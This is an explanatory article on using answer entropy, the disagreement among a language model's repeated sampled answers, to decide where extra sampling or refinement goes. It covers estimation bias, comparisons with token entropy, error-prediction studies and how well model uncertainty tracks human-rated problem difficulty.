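# Answer entropy as a guide to where a language model should spend extra sampling and refinement

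## What does it mean to let disagreement among answers decide where compute goes?

Answer entropy measures how much a language model's final answers vary when it solves the same problem several times. It is zero when every attempt gives the same answer, and it grows as the answers vary more. Engineers can use it to allocate compute, giving further attempts or a round of revision only to problems on which the attempts disagree. Measuring it requires no answer key and no access to the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models that users can reach only through an API.

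Letting disagreement among answers decide where compute goes is a form of test-time scaling. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe test-time scaling as improving predictions by using more computation while the model is in use, typically without lasting changes to the model. The simple alternative, uniform allocation, gives every problem the same number of attempts, whether the model always gets it right or is close to guessing.

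### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can commit a solution to a different method or to an arithmetic error, so two runs on the same problem may diverge after a few words and end with different answers.

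A setting called the temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities stay the same at T = 1, become about 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.7, and become about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial interfaces are still not deterministic at that setting. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process requests in batches of varying size. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the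 total depend on that order.

The variation that matters here comes from deliberately sampling the model repeatedly on the same problem. Each problem then has an answer distribution, which gives the probability that the model ends on each final answer. This distribution also depends on the prompt and the temperature, so changing either can make the same problem look easier or harder.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation in a method called self-consistency, which samples several worked solutions, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled solutions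 reached the correct answer of 25 by different routes. One subtracted both end stretches from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

With forty samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school word problems. The model is long obsolete, but the method remains a standard baseline. More relevant to answer entropy, agreement (the share of samples that give the most common answer) correlated strongly with accuracy, so low agreement could be used as a sign of low confidence. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same (74.1%), because the model rated its right and wrong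 solutions as about equally likely. At least for this model, counting answers gave information that the probability of a single solution did not.

### Putting a number on the spread

Let q(a) be the share of samples that end on answer a. Answer entropy is then the Shannon entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ q(a) log q(a)

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is the sum of −p log p over the different answers that appear, where p is each answer's share of the samples. Some papers call this use of it vote entropy. With ten samples and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten agree, because the only share is 1 and log 1 = 0. If they split 5–5, each half contributes 0.5 × 0.693, for a total of 0.69. If they split 6–3–1, the three terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which add up to 0.90.

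| Split of ten samples | Agreement | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 100% | 0 |
| 8–1–1 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 5–5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 6–3–1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

Agreement and entropy do not always rank problems the same way. The 6–3–1 split has a clearer winner than the 5–5 split but a higher entropy, because it includes a third answer. Both measures are calculated without the correct answer, so ten identical answers have zero entropy whether they are all correct or all repeat the same mistake.

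The simplest way to act on the number needs only two samples per problem. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, illustrates it with four problems and a budget of sixteen samples. Uniform allocation gives each problem four. In the illustration that is enough for the first two problems and too few for the others, where the vote comes out wrong. The alternative begins with two samples on each problem, eight in all. On the first two problems the two answers match, so the entropy is zero and sampling stops. On the third and fourth they differ. Those two problems share the remaining eight samples and finish with six each, and now all four votes come out right at the same total cost. (With two samples the entropy can only be 0 or 0.69. Nguyen divides by the logarithm of the number of samples, which turns the upper value into 1.)

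This diagram shows an idealized case. In practice, two matching answers can both be wrong, and four extra samples may not help with a problem the model cannot solve. More elaborate rules for allocating samples start from the same comparison of answers.

### Sampling again, or revising

Extra compute can go to drawing more samples or to refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites solutions it has already produced. *Self-Refine* (2023) set out the basic loop, in which the same model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The loop needs three prompts and no extra training. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), it usually ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the output stops improving.

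Sampling and refinement change the answer distribution in different ways. A new sample is an independent draw that adds one vote and leaves the existing solutions unchanged. If a model gives a certain wrong answer half the time and the right one 30% of the time, a vote over five samples will sometimes be right by luck, but a vote over five hundred almost never will, because a larger vote is more likely to select the model's most common answer. This is one reason why adding votes eventually stops improving accuracy. Refinement starts from an existing draft, so it can shift the probabilities themselves and move a solution from the wrong answer to the right one. It can also do the reverse, which is called over-correction. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) classes the two approaches as parallel and sequential scaling, and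 reports that no single strategy was best everywhere in tests on eight open models.

In the example above, the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. A reward model, which is a separate model that scores solutions, could pick it out. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds. An outcome reward model learns only from whether a solution's final answer was correct, and it gives the whole solution a single score. A process reward model learns from judgments on each step and estimates the chance that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied those chances to score a whole solution, so ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60. The step scores also show where a solution probably went wrong, which can help a model repair it.

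Reward models use extra compute and make errors. An outcome model can learn to give high scores to faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used an early outcome model, which they called a verifier, to choose among sampled solutions. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. They attributed the drop to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

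### The test problems

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because a program can extract the final number from each answer and compare them. But if the program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, it records disagreement where there is none.

GSM8K, one of three recurring problem sets, was released by Cobbe and colleagues and holds about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. They are now easy for models too. In Nguyen's tests, Gemma3-27B, an open model of moderate size, solved 92.3% with one sample per problem. On such a set, a rule based on disagreement assigns no extra compute to most problems.

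*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, based on ratings from AoPS, a competition mathematics website. The levels are relative to the subject, so the hardest prealgebra and precalculus problems are both rated 5. They describe difficulty for people, so researchers often use MATH to study whether disagreement among a model's answers follows human difficulty. Many use MATH500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back when they moved the rest of the test set into their training data.

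The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With so many possible answers, two wrong solutions seldom match by chance. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) describes the 2024 set as combining that year's two exams, for a total of 30 problems. Each problem is therefore worth over three percentage points, so a small gain on AIME is weak evidence for any method.

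### Where the idea came from

Researchers were using disagreement to direct effort before large language models existed, in the 1990s, when the scarce resource was human labour. To train a program to tag each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, people had to tag many examples by hand, and much of that work gave the program no new information. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, built on an earlier scheme called Query by Committee. They drew several versions of the classifier at random from those that fitted the data so far, had each version vote on a new example, and sent the example to a human annotator if the votes disagreed. They measured disagreement by vote entropy. The simplest variant, which used a committee of two and sent an example for labelling whenever the two votes differed, gave excellent results and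 is nearly the same as the rule in the sixteen-sample illustration.

Research on active learning, where a human labels the examples that a committee of models disagrees on, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. After enough flips, every committee member will bet on heads, so vote entropy is zero, yet the bet still loses 45% of the time. Zero entropy means that more data would not change the decision, but it doesn't measure how often the decision is right. Similarly, unanimous answers from a language model suggest that further samples will not change the vote, but the vote may still be wrong. The analogy breaks down when there is disagreement to resolve, because a human annotator supplies the true label from outside, whereas another sample comes from the same model that produced the disagreement.

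Self-consistency brought voting to language models in 2022, with a fixed number of samples for every problem. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, made the number depend on the votes so far. They reasoned that, after ten samples, an 8–1–1 split justifies more confidence in the leading answer than a 4–4–2 split, so sampling can stop early in the first case but should continue in the second. Across 17 datasets and three models, this reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9, with an average accuracy loss below 0.1 percentage points. Their rule decides separately for each problem when to stop, while Nguyen's rule, from 2026, fixes the total in advance and moves the samples saved to problems that still show disagreement.

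*MAgICoRe* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to refinement. It refines a problem's answers only if reward models give the most common answer a poor score and the answers, weighted by those scores, are widely spread. All other problems go to a weighted vote with no revision. This rule is meant both to save compute and to avoid revising answers that are probably already correct.

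All these methods assume that disagreement identifies the problems that need help and that extra compute helps on those problems. Either assumption can fail without the other. A model's answers may disagree on exactly the problems it gets wrong, but extra compute may still be useless because the right answer never appears. Or extra compute may be effective but go to the wrong problems, while confident mistakes get none.

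## How is answer entropy measured, and how much can a few samples tell?

Measuring answer entropy takes four steps: extract the final answer from each sample, merge answers that mean the same thing, count the votes for each answer, and compute the entropy of the vote shares. The first two steps can introduce errors.

### From solutions to votes

A program called a parser finds the final answer in each solution. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) used a different parser for each kind of task. For word problems, the parser took the final number, and for multiple-choice questions, the letter. For instructions such as "list three colours as a JSON array" (a machine-readable list), it recorded only whether the output obeyed the instruction, so there were two possible answers. Sometimes a parser finds no answer in a sample. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling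 in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) discarded such samples, so a few problems had fewer votes than the rest.

The measured entropy depends heavily on which answers are merged as equivalent. Suppose six of ten samples end on 1/2 and the other four on 0.5. A program that compares text would treat these as different answers and compute an entropy of 0.67, when the true figure is 0. Arana and colleagues' parser avoids this by converting numbers to a common format, so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. A rule that is too loose causes the opposite error. For example, rounding to one decimal place would merge 57.11 with 57.14 and hide a real disagreement.

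Merging matching answers by comparing their text hardly works for computer code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) took majority votes over 32 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Voting raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition, from 56.5% for a single sample to 72.5%, but lowered it slightly on coding problems, from 19.0% to 18.2%.

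### Different ways to score the same votes

There are several ways to summarise the votes. Agreement is the most common, according to *Mirror-Consistency* (2024). Others are the margin between the top two answers, entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of samples K, semantic entropy, and entropy weighted by a reward model's scores. The table applies these measures to two splits of ten samples. In one, two answers get five votes each. In the other, one answer gets five votes and five other answers get one each.

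| Measure | How to compute it | 5–5 | 5–1–1–1–1–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | share of the top answer | 50% | 50% |
| Margin | top share minus second share | 0 points | 40 points |
| Answer entropy | −Σ q log q | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Normalised entropy | answer entropy ÷ log K | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | entropy over clusters of meaning | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Reward-weighted entropy | entropy over shares of total score | 0.33 | 0.49 |

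(The semantic row assumes that each answer has its own meaning. The last row assumes that the reward model gives 0.9 to every sample with the first answer and 0.1 to every other sample.)

The two splits have the same agreement, but margin and entropy rank them in opposite orders. The 5–5 split is less certain by margin, because one more vote would decide it, while a leader four votes ahead will probably stay ahead. The second split is less certain by entropy, because the model has produced six different answers. Margin is therefore the better guide to whether one more sample could change the vote. Arana and colleagues prefer entropy because it also reflects how scattered the losing answers are.

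Nguyen divides entropy by log K, where K is the number of samples, so the result never exceeds 1. These scores are only comparable between problems with the same number of samples, because an even split between two answers scores 1 with two samples and 0.30 with ten.

Semantic entropy extends the merging step to free text, where "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" should count as one answer. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which samples several responses, puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over clusters. The cluster shares can use the responses' probabilities if the provider reveals them, and otherwise come from counts. McCabe and colleagues warn that an implication check that often misses paraphrases can raise the estimate. For numbers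 and multiple-choice letters, the clusters are just the distinct answers, so semantic entropy and answer entropy are in effect the same measure. Arana and colleagues compared the two on tasks of this kind and found almost no difference in performance, but this is little evidence of how they compare on free text.

The reward-weighted version replaces each vote with the score a reward model gives that sample. In the table, this turns a 5–5 split into a 90–10 one. The scores can carry information that the counts lack. When Giannone and colleagues weighted votes this way, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.7% on the 2025 edition of HMMT, a hard student competition run by Harvard and MIT, and from 65.8% to 68.3% on AIME 2026, but did not change on AIME 2025. When all the samples agree, the entropy is still zero, because their one answer receives all the weight however low its scores are.

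### What a small sample leaves out

All these measures describe the samples, but the goal is to learn about the model's answer distribution. The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats each answer's share of the samples as its true probability. This estimate has two faults when there are few samples.

The entropy estimate from K samples cannot exceed log K, because K samples can contain at most K different answers. The maximum is 0.69 for two samples and 1.61 for five, even if the model would spread its answers over fifty values.

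It also runs low on average, because a small sample tends to miss the rarer answers. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard result: the average plug-in estimate is never above the true entropy, and for large samples the shortfall is roughly (r − 1)/2K, where r is the number of possible answers. The Miller–Madow correction, which *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) traces to work from 1955, adds this shortfall back. Since r is unknown, it uses m, the number of different answers in the sample:

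H(corrected) = H + (m − 1)/2K

Take a model that gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Its true answer entropy is 0.90. Averaging over every sample that could come up gives these estimates:

| Samples | Ceiling (log K) | Average plug-in estimate | Average after Miller–Madow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

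The correction removes most of the error with ten samples, but with two it leaves the estimate far too low, partly because the formula is an approximation for large samples. If every sample agrees, m is 1, so the correction adds nothing and the estimate stays at zero. The correction therefore can't help determine whether the true entropy is above zero when the sampled answers are unanimous.

Coverage adjustment, a more elaborate repair, estimates how much of the total probability the observed answers account for, as *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) explains. One simple estimate of coverage, Good–Turing, is 1 minus the fraction of the K samples whose answer appeared only once. A 6–3–1 split has one such answer, so its coverage is 0.9. An estimator that McCabe and colleagues take from ecology, where the problem is to count unseen species, then raises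 the entropy of that split from 0.90 to 1.06. A unanimous sample has no answers seen only once, so this estimator also leaves its entropy at zero.

McCabe and colleagues measured the bias in five open models with up to 12 billion parameters on four question-answering sets, treating semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. Plug-in estimates from ten samples were too low on average. Their adjusted estimator had the smallest error for every model on every set. For Gemma-3-12B, it cut the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69 on biomedical questions with as many as fifteen accepted answers, but only from 0.09 to 0.06 on questions with a single right answer. The bias is thus mainly a problem where a model has many answers to choose from.

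Most allocation rules only need to rank problems, and a biased estimate can still rank them correctly. In the same experiments, estimating how many different answers the model could give flagged wrong responses better than the entropy estimators did. A better estimator can also reduce the number of samples needed. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, used a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about the likely distribution and updates it with each sample. This method detected false responses as well as the standard semantic entropy method while using 59% of the samples.

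### What two samples can tell

The cheapest form of the measure draws two samples and checks whether they match. For the 60/30/10 model, two independent samples agree with probability

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

Suppose the 60% answer is correct. Out of every 100 pairs of samples, on average 36 agree on the right answer and 10 agree on a wrong one, so when two samples agree, they are wrong about 22% of the time (10 out of 46). A single sample is wrong 40% of the time, so agreement is useful evidence but not proof. The other 54 pairs disagree, but 48 of them include the correct answer, and further votes will probably identify it.

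If the 30% answer is correct instead, the samples still agree 46% of the time, but about 80% of those agreements are on a wrong answer. The two samples alone give no way to tell this case from the first.

Requiring more samples to agree makes a unanimous result more reliable if the model's most likely answer is right, and less reliable if it is wrong. Five samples from this model all agree only 8% of the time. About 3% of those unanimous sets are wrong if the most likely answer is right, but about 97% are wrong if the right answer is the one the model gives 30% of the time.

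The test also raises false alarms. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it fails, two samples will disagree 9.5% of the time. A rule based on two samples would then spend more compute on a problem that hardly needs it.

### Token entropy is a different quantity

Papers on this subject often use "entropy" to mean token entropy rather than answer entropy. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Researchers usually average it over many tokens to get one number for a solution.

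Token entropy can be high when answer entropy is low, and vice versa. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", its token entropy at that point is at least 0.69, but the choice has no effect on the answer. A model may also choose between two equally likely methods at one token, then write the remaining thousand tokens with near certainty. Its average token entropy is then close to zero, but its answers may be evenly split if one of the methods is wrong.

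Unlike answer entropy, token entropy can be measured from a single sample, but this requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Token entropy also shows where in the solution the uncertainty lies. *EAGer*, for example, starts alternative lines of reasoning only at tokens with high entropy, which answer entropy could not identify.

Giannone and colleagues found that token entropy depends little on the answer itself. They chose one of 32 solutions by looking for low token entropy near the end, then deleted the final answer from every solution and chose again. Average accuracy across six sets of problems rose slightly, from 47.0% to 48.1%. The useful information was in the reasoning that led to the answer, and counting votes ignores that reasoning.

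### How well each signal predicts errors

Studies that compare these signals usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a signal assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For a test with only two outcomes, such as whether two samples match, AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers that pass and the share of wrong answers that fail.

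Nguyen used it to compare two-sample answer entropy with four signals based on token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five sets of problems, answer entropy scored 0.780 and the other signals scored between 0.662 and 0.742. None of the four is strictly token entropy, because they use only the probability of each token the model wrote.

| Model | Two-sample answer entropy | Best token-probability signal | Worst token-probability signal |
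|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.780 | 0.742 | 0.662 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.533 |

Answer entropy came first each time, although its lead was negligible for the Llama model. It had the advantage of using two samples where its rivals used one. The scoring also helped it, because Nguyen scored it against the vote from those same two samples. When two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so a vote between them can be right at most half the time. Some of the match between disagreement and error therefore comes from the scoring method.

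For all three models, the second-best signal was the improbability of the whole solution, measured as the sum of −log p over its tokens, and the weakest was that sum divided by the number of tokens. Dividing removes the effect of length, so much of the sum's value as a signal may have come from models writing longer solutions to problems they are likely to get wrong.

Giannone and colleagues report a much higher AUROC for true token entropy. They drew 32 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B, dropped unusually long ones, and averaged the token entropy over the last 2,048 tokens of the rest. This average separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of 0.951 on AIME 2024 and 0.952 on AIME 2026.

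That is far higher than Nguyen's 0.780, but the two numbers measure performance on different tasks. Giannone and colleagues called a problem "hard" if the same model got at most 2 of its 32 samples right. The label doesn't measure how hard the problem is for people or whether a particular answer is correct. A problem that the model solves 3 times in 32 counts as easy, even though a vote on it will usually fail. Picking out problems that a model almost never solves is probably easier than judging a single answer, and this method used sixteen times as many samples.

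The sets are also small. AIME 2024 had about five hard problems out of thirty, so the 0.951 score is based on roughly 130 comparisons between a hard problem and an easy one, and one misplaced hard problem could lower it noticeably. Scores were lower on the other three sets, at 0.850 on AIME 2025, 0.792 on HMMT 2025 and 0.807 on HMMT 2026. Length may again explain part of the result, since solutions to the hard AIME 2024 problems were 1.85 times as long as solutions to the others. A fair comparison would compute answer entropy and token entropy from the same samples and test both against the same label.

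In a paper for the student research workshop at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Arana and colleagues tested answer entropy on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These commercial models are all now well behind the strongest ones. Each model answered each of 130 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7. Fifty prompts came from GSM8K, fifty came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), and thirty were instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits.

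All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 9.5% of them. In the other 99 cases the answers split, and the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. A system that answered only when the samples were unanimous would have been right in 90.5% of the cases it answered, compared with about 81% if it had answered them all. But 40 of the 101 errors came from unanimous samples, and no entropy threshold could have caught them.

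By model, AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku and 0.643 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.77. By task, AUROC was 0.963 for constraints, 0.680 for word problems and 0.656 for multiple choice. The constraint score deserves little weight because the "answer" the parser extracts on those tasks is whether the output obeys the constraint, which is also what makes the output correct. Anyone who can compute the entropy there already knows which samples pass and can return one of them. The scores for word problems and multiple choice are a better guide to ordinary problems.

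Arana and colleagues also found that results did not change for any entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5, and they took this as a sign that the threshold needs no careful tuning. The results stayed the same because five samples can split in only seven ways, and the smallest entropy above zero, for a 4–1 split, is 0.5004. Every threshold in that range therefore accepts only unanimous answers. A threshold of 0.6 also accepts 4–1 splits, and accuracy falls to 84.2%. Judging from the reported figures, when one sample disagreed with the other four, the majority answer was right a little less than half the time.

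Del and colleagues give the clearest picture of how the signal improves with more samples, and they did it with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They tested agreement in three open models on 17 tasks. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
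| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Most of the gain comes between two samples and five, but results vary widely around the averages. On AIME problems, agreement reached 0.900 with eight samples. On GSM8K, one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 0.570 with two samples and only 0.597 with eight, as would be expected if it repeated most of its few mistakes every time. Long reasoning may also weaken the signal. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and with short reasoning, using the same total number of tokens, agreement was a markedly worse guide with long reasoning. If a model considers and rejects several answers before settling on one, its final votes may show less of its uncertainty.

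Asking the model for its confidence helped more than drawing extra samples. Del and colleagues had each model state a confidence from 1 to 100 with its answer, divided it by 100, and averaged the result with agreement. In mathematics, the combination reached 0.842 with two samples, compared with 0.794 for agreement alone and 0.814 for stated confidence alone with eight.

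## Do models and people find the same problems hard?

On average they do, since a model's answers vary more on problems that people rate as harder. The match is loose for individual problems and seems to weaken as models improve. It also looks closer or looser depending on the study's definition of human difficulty.

### What "hard for people" can mean

Many mathematics problem sets assign difficulty levels based on where a problem appeared. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces the AoPS scale, which rates problems from 1 to 10 by contest and position within the contest. Question 8 of an AIME exam gets a 4 and question 14 gets a 6, regardless of how well students did on them. For competitions that AoPS had not rated, *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad problems, used ratings from GPT-4o rather than from people.

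The share of people who solve a problem is a more direct measure, and the AMC, a series of American school contests, publishes it for each question. But the share depends on who took part. A problem that 40% of AIME entrants solve is harder than one that 40% of AMC entrants solve, because students qualify for AIME by doing well on the AMC.

Experts can also estimate difficulty by reading the problem. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difficulty of each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the average of two experts' ratings on a four-point scale.

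The most careful measure is a rating fitted to the results of many solvers, which allows for how strong each solver was. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, produces such ratings. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a solver of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of solving a problem is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of who solved what. Ding and colleagues used item response theory for AMC, AIME and similar problems. For programming problems and chess puzzles they used Glicko-2, which is related to the Elo rating system used in chess. They fitted the GSM8K ratings to the results of thousands of language models, so those ratings describe difficulty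 for models, not people.

### The comparison with MATH levels

MAgICoRe chooses which problems to refine based partly on entropy. Chen and colleagues tested whether its choices match human ratings of difficulty by comparing its easy and hard labels with MATH's levels. They counted levels 1 and 2 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and left out level 3.

Precision is the share of problems the classifier marks as hard that are at level 4 or 5. Recall is the share of level 4 and 5 problems that the classifier marks as hard. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

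| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAgICoRe's classifier | 86.3 | 67.6 | 75.8 |
| Random labels | 68.4 | 49.6 | 57.5 |
| Asking the model for a label | 65.9 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling every problem hard | 68.4 | 100 | 81.2 |

The last row is not from the paper. It follows from the precision of random labels, which roughly equals the share of hard problems, about 68%. With so many hard problems, a rule that labels every problem hard gets a higher F1 than MAgICoRe. That rule would be useless for allocating compute, so its higher score reflects a limitation of F1 more than a flaw in the classifier. The gap between 75.8 and 57.5 is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier works.

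The precision and recall can be turned into counts. Out of 100 problems, of which 68 are hard, the classifier gives roughly these results:

| | Level 4 or 5 | Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked hard | 46 | 7 |
| Marked easy | 22 | 25 |

The classifier correctly labels 68% of the hard problems and 77% of the easy ones. The average of the two, 72%, is a fairer summary, because labeling problems at random and labeling every problem hard both score 50%. The classifier therefore tracks human levels only moderately, and nearly half of the problems it marks easy are at level 4 or 5.

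The test also can't show how much of this is due to entropy, because MAgICoRe's classifier uses the scores of two reward models as well. Entropy alone might do better or worse. Leaving out level 3 made the task easier by removing the problems closest to the boundary.

Asking the model how hard each problem was worked badly because it called almost everything easy. When asked for a confidence score, it was confident about every problem. Results with later models are mixed. In *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), a teacher model's ratings were typically within one level of the human label. The student model was off by about two levels and gave most problems the lowest rating. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on items from a large reading and writing exam. All of them struggled to recognise the hard items, and GPT 5.4, which is more capable than most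 of the others, tended to underestimate the items' difficulty.

### Trends across levels and individual problems

Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of answer entropy in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* They sampled 40 solutions to each of MATH's 7,500 training problems from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For every model, the number of different answers rose with the problem's human-assigned difficulty level. Wrong answers were more varied than right ones.

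Yeom and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict answer entropy before the model writes anything. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the problem, with weights chosen to best predict the entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B, predicted entropy rose across the five difficulty levels of MATH500 and was higher still on AMC and AIME problems. This supports a link between entropy and human difficulty more directly than MAgICoRe's test does, because it doesn't involve a reward model. But the AIME values are predictions from a probe trained on MATH, and they did not test larger models.

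Averages can also rise across difficulty levels when the match on individual problems is weak. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict difficulty ratings in DeepMath, a set of advanced problems, and applied them to MATH500. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average prediction rose at every level, from 3.26 at level 1 to 3.85 at level 5. Yet Spearman's rank correlation across individual problems was only 0.25, where 1 means that two measures put the problems in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Levels could likewise overlap a lot in entropy, despite the rise that Yeom and colleagues found.

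On DeepMath itself, Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty ratings with the probe, with entropy and with a simple token count:

| Model | Probe | First-token entropy | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.246 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.101 |

When Lee and colleagues controlled for the probe's prediction, the correlation for first-token entropy fell to 0.372, 0.056 and −0.083 in the three models, so entropy added almost nothing for two of them. These two low values are not evidence against answer entropy, because the study measured token entropy at the start of the response.

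The probe's own scores should be discounted somewhat. On MATH500 they fell to between 0.25 and 0.47, partly because its five coarse difficulty levels produce many ties. Lee and colleagues describe the DeepMath ratings as human annotations. If a language model supplied some of them, as one did for Omni-MATH, another model's activations would probably predict them more easily.

They also tested the probes on MAgICoRe's task, separating levels 1–2 from levels 4–5. AUROC was 0.775 for the Qwen model, 0.753 for Llama and 0.639 for the DeepSeek model, compared with about 0.72 for MAgICoRe's classifier, the average calculated above. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but it suggests that a probe can follow human difficulty levels about as well as a method that samples many solutions and scores them with two reward models.

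### What a model's activations contain

Activations predict human difficulty ratings well. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, using 500 problems from each problem set. The best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 on AMC problems and 0.81 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where both sets of ratings are based on human results. On GSM8K, where the ratings come from language models, the best probe reached only 0.58.

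Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode human difficulty better than they encode difficulty for models. But the two kinds of label came from different problem sets, and GSM8K covers a much narrower range of difficulty than a national contest does. A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed this confound by using the same AMC problems for both. It measured difficulty for each model by that model's own success rate. Probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

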